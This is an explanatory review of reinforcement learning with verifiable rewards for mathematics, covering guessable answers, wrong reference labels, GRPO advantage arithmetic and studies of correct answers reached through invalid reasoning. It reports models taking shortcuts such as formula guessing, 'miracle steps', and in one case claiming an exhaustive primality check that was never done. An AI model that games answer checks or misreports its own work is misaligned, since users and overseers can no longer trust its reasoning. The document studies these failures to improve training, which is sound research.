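# Guessable answers and wrong reference answers in mathematics datasets for reinforcement learning

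## What can a model exploit when the answer checker makes no mistakes?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using a program that scores each output. In mathematics, the program compares a solution's final answer with an answer stored alongside the problem, and returns 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they are not. The name comes from the training recipe of Tülu 3, an open language model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular in 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1. Most open reasoning models now depend on it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, attributes RLVR's appeal to a reward that takes few resources to compute, no need for human annotation, and a widespread assumption that such a reward is hard to game.

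Much of the work on that assumption concerns the program that compares the answers, but the problems themselves can also be flawed. Some have answers that a model can get right without solving the problem. Others have a stored answer that is wrong, or that is only one of several right ones. On problems like these, even a program that compares answers perfectly rewards bad reasoning or fails to reward good reasoning.

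### One problem through a training step

A dataset might pair the problem "How many positive divisors does 36 have?" with the answer 9. This stored answer is the *reference answer*, or label. The model being trained, called the *policy*, receives the problem in a prompt that also specifies the format of the reply. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a prompt that asked for the reasoning before the answer. They also required the final answer to a mathematics problem to be in a set form, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it. The reasoning before the final answer is the *chain of thought*.

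The policy then attempts the same problem many times. The attempts differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Each complete attempt is a *rollout*. DeepSeek-AI drew 16 rollouts per problem and used 32 problems in each training step, which makes 512 rollouts per step.

Suppose the group for the divisor problem has eight rollouts. Three factor 36 into 2² × 3² and multiply (2 + 1)(2 + 1) to get 9. A fourth also answers 9, but it uses a made-up rule of squaring the number's largest prime factor. The rule fails for 100, which also has nine divisors, because it gives 25. The other four miscount and answer 8 or 10.

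Next, a program extracts the final answer from each rollout, and the *checker* compares it with the reference answer, 9. Four rollouts receive a reward of 1 and four receive 0, so the *pass rate*, the share of rollouts whose answers match the reference, is one half. This step does not check the chain of thought. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward for correct formatting but deliberately placed no constraint on the reasoning.

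What remains is to turn eight zeros and ones into a change in the policy. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It gives rollout *i*, with reward *r_i*, an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the *G* rollouts in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. In words: subtract the group's average reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ from each other. A rollout that did better than its siblings gets a positive number, and one that did worse gets a negative number. In the divisor example the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the four matching rollouts get +1 and the other four get −1. Had only one of the eight matched, it would have received about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38,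 because the formula gives a rare success more weight.

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the made-up rule is weighted the same as the 9 that follows it, and the same as the factorization in the three rollouts that factor properly.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put this into a compact identity. If *k* of the *G* rollouts earn the reward, the update for that problem, leaving aside clipping and other regularizers, is

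$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average, over the rewarded rollouts, of the parameter change that would make each one more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same average over the unrewarded ones. The factor in front is largest when half the rollouts are rewarded and zero when all or none are, so a problem that the policy always gets right, or always gets wrong, contributes nothing to the update. The nonsense rollout has a weight of one quarter in $\bar{s}_+$, the same as each of the three sound ones.

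### Checker errors and problem flaws

Rewards can be wrong because the checker misjudges whether two answers are equal. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference by construction. Each checker accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. For one common configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures. It could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Another checker accepted wrong answers because it tolerated a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. When the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted every off-by-one answer it judged.

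Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, so nearly every answer these checkers accept equals the reference, but they reject roughly a tenth of the answers that do. *TinyV* (2025) attributes these rejections mainly to ordinary language mixed into the response or the reference answer. Replacing the rules with a language model recovers many of the rejected answers, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that such checkers, though more accurate on fixed test sets, were easier to hack during training. Another option is to simplify the answers. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, had a language model modify problems so that every answer became an integer. For example, a problem whose answer had the form (a + √b)/c was changed to ask for a + b + c.

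Even a perfect equality test gives an accurate reward only if the stored answer is correct. Zhu and Kang (2026) make this point in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, where they divide reward noise into verifier errors and annotation errors. They argue that verifier errors can often be fixed with better engineering, while annotation errors are the persistent bottleneck.

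Their division is useful but doesn't cover the divisor problem, where the label and the equality test are both right and a quarter of the reward still went to nonsense. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the designer intends to reward. Gupta and Joshi state explicitly that if the intended reward is for valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

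Developers mostly intend training to reward correct reasoning. In *Big-Math*, a dataset of 250,000 problems for reinforcement learning, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) hold that reasoning correctly matters more than answering correctly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek called the final answer an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, since flawed logic or lucky errors can also produce a correct answer.

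So it makes sense to treat both guessable answers and wrong reference answers as flaws in the problem, separate from checker errors. Three such flaws recur in mathematics datasets.

A model can guess the right answer when only a few answers are possible. "What is the remainder when 7²⁰²⁶ is divided by 4?" has the answer 1. Every power of 7 is odd, so the remainder can only be 1 or 3. A rollout that relies on the false rule that large powers always leave remainder 1 still gets the correct answer. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes the simple, easily guessed answers to some complex questions as a practical problem.

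A multiple-choice question can remain easy to guess after its options are removed. For example, "Is a triangle with sides 7, 9 and 12 (A) acute, (B) right or (C) obtuse?" becomes "What kind of triangle has sides 7, 9 and 12?", which still has the same three possible answers. The correct one is "obtuse", and a model can reach it through the faulty argument that one side is longer than the other two, which is true of every triangle with three different sides.

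A reference answer can be wrong, or the problem can be ambiguous. An example of a wrong reference is "What is the sum of the interior angles of a hexagon, in degrees?" stored with the answer 540, which is the sum for a pentagon. The correct sum is 720. An ambiguous problem has several defensible answers, but the dataset stores only one. For example, "Find an integer x with x² − 5x + 6 = 0" has 2 as its reference, though 3 is equally correct. Zhu and Kang found ambiguous problems in a training set in use.

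A *lucky answer* is a final answer that matches the reference although the reasoning is invalid, as in the remainder and triangle examples. A problem's *guess rate* is the probability that a rollout without valid reasoning ends in the reference answer. A *guessable problem* has a guess rate high enough for lucky answers to occur regularly in training.

### Which rollouts get paid

Crossing the quality of the reasoning with the outcome of a perfect comparison gives four cells.

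| | Final answer matches the reference (reward 1) | Final answer does not match (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning valid** | Deserved reward | Reward wrongly withheld: wrong label; ambiguous problem with a different answer stored; rewritten item that needed its options to have a single answer |
| **Reasoning invalid** | Undeserved reward, a lucky answer: small answer range; rewritten item with few possible answers; wrong label that the policy happens to produce | Reward rightly withheld |

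Rewritten multiple-choice items appear twice because removing the options can leave the answer guessable, as in the triangle question, or make more than one answer correct. If "Which of these is prime: 51, 53 or 57?" becomes "Find a prime between 50 and 60", 59 is also correct, but the dataset still lists only 53.

Wrong labels also appear twice, and they leave the top left cell empty. Valid reasoning about the hexagon leads to 720, so no valid rollout can match 540, and every reward given on that problem is undeserved. A rollout gets the reward by making the same mistake as whoever wrote the label, for example by multiplying 180 by n − 3 instead of n − 2. If the policy sometimes makes that mistake, 540 is a *reachable* wrong label. A label of 7,341 would be just as wrong but, in practice, unreachable, because no rollout would ever match it. All the rewards in the group would be zero, and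 the problem would waste computation without reinforcing a mistake.

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the left-hand column as a sum. Their setting is multiple choice, but the decomposition holds for any answer format:

$$P(\text{reward}) = P(\text{match} \mid \text{valid})\,P(\text{valid}) + P(\text{match} \mid \text{invalid})\,P(\text{invalid})$$

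They call the second product "spurious rewards", and its first factor is the guess rate. The top right cell doesn't worry them because they attribute it to formatting slips and failures to follow instructions, which the designer wants to give a reward of zero. That is reasonable as long as the labels are correct and unique. When a label is wrong, the policy's correct solutions also fall in that cell and get a reward of zero.

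Once the checker compares answers correctly, a better equality test can't move rollouts between these cells, because it takes only two answers as input. Consider two rollouts on the remainder problem, one with a proof and one with the false rule, both ending in 1. The checker receives the pair (1, 1) in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. For the hexagon, it receives (720, 540) and correctly reports that the answers differ. Improving a faulty checker corrects the column in which a rollout lands, but not the row, which depends on information the checker never receives.

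Telling the rows apart takes more judgment. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) draws the most careful boundary, based on the role a technique plays in the solution. Testing candidates is legitimate if the search covers every case or the check is conclusive. It is a shortcut if the model recalls a plausible answer, confirms that it fits some of the conditions and never rules out the other candidates. Likewise, a general claim needs a proof or full coverage of the cases, not just a pattern in the first few.

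Ren and colleagues also require a solution to use the skill the problem was meant to test, which is a stricter standard than validity. One of their examples asks for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated the sixth root, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied sequences of primes until one gave the right product. They class this as a hack. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so a matching product proves the answer as well as any derivation could. That rollout belongs in the top row of the table above.

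The Kimi Team argue that a model should sometimes take a wrong step in its chain of thought, as long as it notices and recovers, because trial and error is part of what it needs to learn. They give this as a reason to reward the final answer and leave individual steps unscored. A chain of thought should therefore be judged by whether the argument that finally supports its answer is sound.

### An exploit without intent

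The policy does not trick the checker in any of the examples above. The checker works as designed, and the policy does not have to represent the checker, the label or the fact that it is in training. Some accounts of RLVR dismiss the danger because they assume that exploitation requires deliberate trickery. A review by Srivastava and Aggarwal, as Gupta and Joshi summarize it, presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Even if that is true, it does not rule out the exploits described above.

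The advantage is calculated from rewards and doesn't take the model's aims into account. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) treats reasoning as a series of choices and shows that the expected update reinforces a choice if it raises the chance of passing verification and suppresses it if it lowers that chance. A model can therefore keep earning reward while relying on wrong intermediate steps. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined rollouts with correct answers and poor reasoning, and describes such a model as hacking its reward "unintentionally". Gupta and Joshi make the more general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

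The same mechanism usually favors sound reasoning, which is why RLVR works. R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI's first model trained this way, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with integer answers, without any reward for the quality of its reasoning. Factoring a number helps on every divisor problem, while squaring its largest prime gives the right answer for 36 and almost no other number, so training on a varied dataset penalizes the bad rule more than it rewards it. The theoretical paper on compositional reasoning proves a version of this result. Training converges on the correct chain of steps when the correct choices have a large enough advantage in passing verification, and otherwise can settle on something worse.

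On a guessable problem, invalid reasoning receives reward almost as often as valid reasoning, and it receives reward more often when the reference answer is a wrong one that a model can reach through faulty reasoning. For example, if the reference answer to the hexagon question is wrongly given as 540, and two rollouts out of eight answer 540 while six answer 720, GRPO gives the two wrong rollouts an advantage of about +1.73 each and the six correct ones about −0.58 each.

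## When does guessing earn reward, and how does training amplify it?

The guess rate *p* is the chance that a rollout without valid reasoning matches the reference answer. It depends on the policy as well as the problem, since two policies can make different errors.

### What sets the guess rate

As a baseline, a policy that guesses evenly among *n* possible answers is right with probability *p* = 1/*n*, so it has a one-in-seven chance of guessing a remainder on division by 7.

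Real answers are much less evenly spread. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) sorted the answers to 7,399 training problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The answer was an integer from −10 to 10 for 24.4% of them, and it was 2 for about 199 problems, or 2.69% of the whole set. On the small-integer problems, a policy that always answers 2 would therefore be right 11% of the time, compared with 4.8% for one that guesses evenly among the 21 values.

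The ten most common answers together cover 20.6% of the problems. The paper gives this figure as the score for guessing at random among the ten, but a policy that guessed this way would be right only about 2.1% of the time, slightly less often than one that always answered 2.

The wording of a problem narrows the guess further. "Find the number of" rules out fractions and negative numbers. A stated bound can narrow it more, as in "a prime less than 20", which leaves eight candidates.

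A small range does not guarantee a high guess rate, though. The answer to "How many real solutions does x³ − 3x + 1 = 0 have?" can only be 1, 2 or 3, and it is 3. The same question about x³ + x + 1 = 0 has the same three possible answers, but the correct one is 1. If nearly all of a policy's invalid rollouts use the false rule that every cubic has three real solutions, the guess rate is close to 1 for the first question and close to 0 for the second.

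An answer can also be easy to guess when the range of possible answers is large. One example is the problem "Two positive numbers add up to 200. What is the largest possible value of their product?" A random guess would almost certainly miss the answer, 10,000, but a rollout can easily reach it by trying an even split of 100 and 100, without showing that equal numbers give the maximum.

### Systematic preference and blind chance

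The guess rate is one factor in the spurious rewards that Guo and colleagues separate from deserved ones. For a multiple-choice question they model it as a mixture:

$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{invalid}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of options, including the correct one. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of invalid reasoning that ends in a random pick. The rest follows a systematic preference, which lands on the correct option with probability *s*. When the wrong options, or *distractors*, are obviously wrong, *s* is high because even a bad argument tends to end at the right option. It is low when the distractors match the policy's own misconceptions, since bad arguments then tend to end at a distractor.

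With four options and λ = 0.5, the guess rate is 0.3 + 0.125, or 42.5%, when distractors are weak and *s* = 0.6. It drops to 17.5%, below the 25% of a blind guess, when distractors are strong and *s* = 0.1. Adding options directly reduces only the λ/*n* term. Guo and colleagues had a model and then people judge responses, and found that lucky answers fell from 24.1% to 9.5% when the number of options rose from two to ten. Pure chance would predict a fivefold drop. Systematic preference may explain the smaller drop, although the extra options could also have changed how often the reasoning failed.

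The formula is better for thinking with than for measuring, because many pairs of λ and *s* fit any one observed rate. But it extends easily to free-response problems:

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,s + \lambda\,u(a^*)$$

where *a*\* is the reference answer and *u*(*a*\*) is the probability that a blind guess produces it. The preference term *s* now covers false rules, patterns that nobody has proved and half-remembered answers. For the product problem, *u* is practically zero and *s* does all the work. For a problem where the policy has no idea and writes a small integer, most of the guess rate comes from *u*.

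Wang and colleagues separate reasoning from guessing in a similar way. If *v* is the probability that a rollout reasons validly, and valid reasoning always gives the reference answer, the pass rate is *v* + (1 − *v*)*p*. The share of the reward that goes to lucky answers is then

$$\frac{(1-v)\,p}{v + (1-v)\,p}$$

With a guess rate of 5%, lucky answers account for about 5% of the reward on a problem that the policy solves properly in half of its rollouts. Their share rises to 31% if the policy solves the problem in one rollout out of ten, and to 83% if it solves it in one out of a hundred.

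Wang and colleagues' conclusion that guessing matters most early in training is doubtful. They class an answer as bounded if a random answer of the same form would match it at least about 0.5% of the time. They found bounded answers for 69.2% of the easiest MATH problems and 45.9% of the hardest, and reasoned that a policy mainly succeeds on easy problems early in training. But a policy that solves an easy problem properly has little need to guess. The bounded answers among the hardest problems look more worrying, because valid solutions there are rare enough for most correct answers to be lucky guesses.

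### One match among sixteen rollouts

GRPO gives the most weight to matches that are rare. If *k* of the *G* rollouts match the reference, the mean reward is *k*/*G* and the standard deviation is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. Putting these into the advantage formula gives

$$A_{\text{match}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{miss}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

*DAPO* uses groups of 16 and rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The different reward values change nothing here because the mean and standard deviation rescale with them.

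| Matches among 16 rollouts | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A single lucky answer on a hard problem therefore gets a weight of 3.87, nearly four times what a careful solution gets when half the group succeeds. Developers want that extra weight for rare valid solutions, but the formula depends only on *k* and *G*, so lucky answers get the same weight.

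The factor of 3.87 applies to each rollout and overstates the effect on the whole update. By Bay and Yearick's identity, a group with one match pushes the policy only about half as hard in total as an evenly split group, but the whole upward push goes to one chain of thought. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, has a milder version of the same imbalance, giving a lone match an advantage of 0.94 and a match in an evenly split group 0.50.

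If no rollout solves the problem properly and each guess independently has probability *p* of matching the reference answer, the chance of at least one match in 16 rollouts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶.

| Guess rate | Equivalent to an even guess among | At least one lucky answer | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 answers | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 answers | 15% | 14% |
| 5% | 20 answers | 56% | 37% |
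| 25% | 4 answers | 99% | 5% |

With 16 answers per group, even a guess rate of 1% produces a lucky answer in about one group in seven. At 25%, the average group has four lucky answers, and each gets a smaller advantage than a single lucky answer would.

Wang and colleagues' method, SignBalance, removes the extra weight that GRPO gives rare matches by giving every match the same advantage, and scales the advantages of misses to balance those of matches. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on MATH. It averaged 36.6 over eight benchmarks with SignBalance, compared with 34.2 with GRPO. With SignBalance, it scored higher on AQuA, a five-option test (35.4 versus 29.5), but lower on MATH-500, which has free-response questions (53.6 versus 56.6). This is roughly what one would expect if the extra weight had been helping rare valid solutions as well as lucky answers. But it is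 weak evidence about guessing, because the team picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmark average that they report, and they did not measure whether the reasoning itself improved. SignBalance also still rewards lucky answers, though less heavily.

### What dynamic sampling keeps

A group contributes nothing to the update if its rollouts all match or all miss the reference answer. *DAPO* therefore adds *dynamic sampling*, which drops these groups and draws more problems until the batch is full of mixed groups. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of *G* rollouts is mixed as 1 − *q*^*G* − (1 − *q*)^*G*, where *q* is the pass rate. For small *q* this is close to *Gq*, so a hard problem's chance of entering the batch is nearly proportional to how often its rollouts match.

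Suppose the policy never solves a problem properly but guesses the reference answer in 1% of rollouts. Dynamic sampling drops the 85% of the problem's groups in which every rollout misses. Nearly all of the remaining 15% have exactly one match, which gets an advantage of 3.87. The problem therefore contributes to training only when a guess succeeds. A developer who looked only at the kept groups would see a pass rate of 6.7% and might reasonably think that the policy was starting to learn.

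The filter doesn't create this bias, since the groups it drops would not have affected the update anyway. It does change the number of mixed groups in each update, and as training goes on, more groups must be drawn to find them. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% over the training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the same rise occurred under dynamic sampling, the number of groups drawn for each one kept would increase from about 1.7 to 3.2.

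This can increase the share of the batch that comes from guessing. Suppose the policy always solves 500 of 1,000 problems, sometimes solves 400, and never solves the other 100 but guesses their answers correctly 5% of the time. About 56 of those 100 produce a mixed group, as do the 400 it sometimes solves, so guessing accounts for 12% of the batch. Later, the policy always solves 800, sometimes solves 100, and still never solves the same 100. The 56 groups with lucky guesses now make up 36% of the batch, although the policy has not become better at guessing.

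It is less clear how many mixed groups in real training have a single match. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* (2026) tracked 512 problems that combine images and text, with eight rollouts each, over 60 training steps. Between 31% and 44% of the mixed groups were split seven to one. Those groups include some with a single miss, so the percentages are only an upper limit for groups with a single match, and some of the single matches would have been valid solutions.

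Guessing can also hide problems that a policy cannot solve. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) defines a problem as unsolvable if none of 64 attempts matches the reference answer, and finds 147 such problems among 2,000 competition problems for a small Qwen3 model. If a policy cannot solve a problem but guesses its answer 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of at least one match in 64 attempts, so the problem would rarely be classed as unsolvable.

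### Does guessing average out?

There is a good argument that none of this matters much. Most guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess gets a negative advantage. Gupta and Joshi point out that if wrong outputs earn reward at a constant rate, subtracting the group average removes that constant and leaves a weaker signal in the right direction. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models training as a competition between kinds of solution. In its model, such errors change how fast good solutions win, but good solutions still win as long as they earn reward more often than bad ones. With correct labels, valid reasoning always earns the reward and guessing earns it with probability *p*, so valid reasoning is rewarded more often whenever *p* is below 1.

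The argument holds if the policy sometimes solves the problem properly. Suppose that 10% of its rollouts are valid and 25% of the rest guess the right answer. In a large group, valid solutions and lucky guesses both get an advantage of about +1.44, while unlucky guesses get −0.69. Because three in four guesses are unlucky, invalid rollouts average −0.16 and become less likely relative to valid ones.

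Guessing still weakens the training signal from valid solutions. If only 1% of rollouts are valid and guesses never match the reference answer, a valid solution in a group of 16 has an average advantage of 3.7. If guesses match 25% of the time, that average falls to 1.6 because more answers in the group match.

When the policy never solves the problem, nothing outcompetes the guesses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, derive the expected advantage of an invalid rollout in a large group. With correct labels it is

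$$-\frac{v\,(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

The pressure against invalid reasoning is proportional to *v*, the share of valid rollouts. When *v* is zero, there is no such pressure, because the advantages of lucky and unlucky guesses cancel exactly. For example, if 25% of guesses are correct, a quarter of the rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58.

The policy can learn a good deal even when the average is zero. If a guess is blind, the argument before it doesn't affect whether it matches, so over many groups the updates for and against any style of argument should roughly cancel. But every match on a problem ends in the same answer, so the policy can learn to write that answer without learning how to derive it. And if the guesses come from false rules, the rules that match more often gain at the expense of the others. In the formula for *p*, the averaging argument holds for the blind-chance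 term but not for the preference term *s*. Only problems on which a false rule fails can correct it, and a dataset may not have enough of them. For example, if most of its cubics have three real solutions, the false rule about cubics will keep earning reward.

Experiments with faulty checkers show a similar divide. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal addition and subtraction with corrupted rewards. Accepting wrong answers at random, at moderate rates, only delayed learning. When the checker instead accepted any answer close enough to the true one, nearly every wrong answer earned reward by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off below what an accurate checker achieved. Lucky answers come from a checker that works, but a policy can learn to produce a false rule reliably, just as it can learn to produce near misses. Random rewards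 can also do harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the labels with random integers, valid reasoning almost never earned reward, and the model ended up worse than before training.

Problems that a policy solves very rarely fall in between. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a text puzzle in which a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures a hammer becomes the better choice. They trained small language models on games in which players rarely made that switch in time, then applied GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training instead cut the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because the models kept winning with the key. A run had even odds of learning the switch when about 35 groups were expected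 to contain a win with the hammer. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

The key in that puzzle is an imperfect analogy for a guess, because it is a sensible choice that usually works. Still, a guess that matches the reference answer a quarter of the time is rewarded often, and training can reinforce it at the expense of a better method that the policy hardly ever tries.

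A model can also learn a skill on one problem and use it on another. In one of the puzzle runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned to switch on other obstacles. Similarly, a policy that never solves a particular mathematics problem might learn the missing step from a different one, and valid reasoning could then compete with guessing. This seems to be uncommon for the hardest problems, since *Unlocking the Unsolvable* found that most of its unsolvable problems gave almost no signal throughout training.

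A policy that occasionally matches the reference answer may also fail to improve. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* used dynamic sampling and followed problems that a policy initially solved less than 10% of the time. For a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, 25.6% of these problems improved steadily, while another 30.2% earned some reward but never improved. Fixing every group at one match and seven misses, with old matches replayed when new ones ran out, made no difference. The parameter updates computed from these matches had little in common with those from other problems, as one would expect if the answers were lucky and the arguments behind them were bad and unrelated. The paper instead attributes the failure to flaws in how the model represents the problems, and its experiments do not separate the two explanations. When training ran for longer, the reward on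 some of these problems rose sharply, but accuracy on the validation problems fell.

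## How often do models reach correct answers without valid reasoning?

The guess rates in the examples so far were assumed. Measuring how often lucky answers occur requires reading solutions that end in the right answer and deciding whether the argument supports it. Most studies that do this examine finished models' solutions to test problems, and far fewer examine the rollouts that earn reward during training.

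### Evaluations of finished models

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators check, step by step, solutions from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models that reached correct answers. The annotators looked for skipped reasoning, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, and could ignore slips that didn't affect the answer. They found flawed solutions across models and benchmarks. Drawing more samples or guiding the search with a reward model did not make the flaws much rarer.

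In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took model solutions to 112 competition problems with final answers, kept those with correct answers, and had judges grade the proofs. The 13 judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 5% per judge if their errors are independent. Gemini's loss is not much larger than this grading error, though o3's clearly is. The prompt asked for full solutions, so the arguments may be more careful than those in an ordinary rollout.

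Ren and colleagues examine 3,528 solutions that eleven more recent models wrote for hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They define a *solution hack* as a correct answer reached by replacing an essential step with a shortcut.

A model can reach a correct answer without valid reasoning in several ways. It may search for the answer numerically, or try candidates and stop at the first one that fits. It may extend a pattern from a few cases, propose a formula and fit it, or guess the answer and check only that it is consistent with the conditions. One model, asked to find the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, stated a formula as if it were known, checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038.

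To measure how often models reach correct answers through shortcuts instead of valid reasoning, Ren and colleagues gave 300 solutions to blinded experts with PhDs, one expert per solution. The researchers used the experts' labels to calibrate a panel of three language models that vote on each solution. No model votes on its own solutions. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions. It caught 61% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

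The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. In mathematics alone, the rates were 0.5%, 38.3% and 41.3%. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, even though the definition requires a correct one. The share of correct answers that rely on a shortcut, which is what matters for reward, ranged from 8.2% to 44.1%.

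| Model | Accuracy | All solutions flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flagged solutions with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 46% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 43% |
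| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the other three and only roughly approximates the guess rate, because the panel should count honest mistakes as clean and some of the searches it flags are sound. Stronger models mostly guess less often, but more of their guesses are correct. GPT-4.1 took shortcuts in 60% of its solutions and reached the correct answer in 7% of those, while GPT-5.5 took shortcuts in 22% and reached the correct answer in 46% of those.

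Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the panel misses more shortcuts than it wrongly flags, but the margin on the labelled sample is small, with 40 misses and 32 false alarms. Among solutions with fewer shortcuts, false alarms could outnumber misses. Their results from an earlier version of the judge, a single Gemini model, support the claim better. After they corrected its flags using the error rates from the expert labels, the estimate for the three strongest models in mathematics rose from 31% to about 37%.

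Shortcuts also seem more common when the answer is short and easy to check. The rate was 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark whose answers are mostly formulas. This could be because an integer is easier to search for than a formula, but the two sets of questions also differ in subject. Ren and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

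The study also tested prompts that forbade shortcuts and let models abstain. With the strictest prompt, three models' accuracy in mathematics fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, but the share of answers that were correct and that the panel did not consider hacks fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from hacks. However, the same expert labels shaped both the prompt and the panel, so both would share any mistakes about what counts as a hack.

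### Should a search count as invalid reasoning?

A search can prove its answer, as the search for six consecutive primes with a given product did. Other searches need a further proof. For example, bisection that narrows a root to between 3.99 and 4.01 shows that the root is 4 only if the model has already shown that the root is an integer.

Ren and colleagues reject even the conclusive search for the primes because it bypasses the skill being tested. That rule is reasonable for a benchmark but makes less sense for training, where a conclusive search is a method worth keeping.

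This dispute changes the totals only a little. Numerical search and enumeration make up about 16% of the flagged solutions in mathematics, so excluding all of them would lower a rate of 40% to about 33%. Formula guessing is the largest category, at 44%, followed by answer guessing at 25%. These shares are uncertain because the experts and an earlier version of the judge chose the same category for fewer than half of the solutions that both had flagged.

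A model can also describe a search it never carried out, which is a greater difficulty. One model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The automatic judge accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867. A judge that evaluates a chain of thought by its style of argument will miss this kind of failure.

The choice of standard matters more when judges look for any error. Ren and colleagues ran a conventional step checker on 117 correct solutions that their definition counted as clean, and it flagged errors in 53% of them. Percentages from studies with different definitions are therefore not comparable, even when the models and problems are similar.

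### Miracle steps and hard problems

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Four annotators then examined solutions in which the model reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and sorted 131 flaws into six types. Of these flaws, 21 were what the team calls *miracle steps*, where the argument breaks down and the correct expression then appears without any derivation.

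Many of the other flaws are milder. The largest group is 34 solutions that neglect a condition, for example by dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 15 contain an error that did not affect the answer. A strict grader would reject all of these, but the annotators who examined the Llama and Qwen2.5-Math solutions might have accepted many of them.

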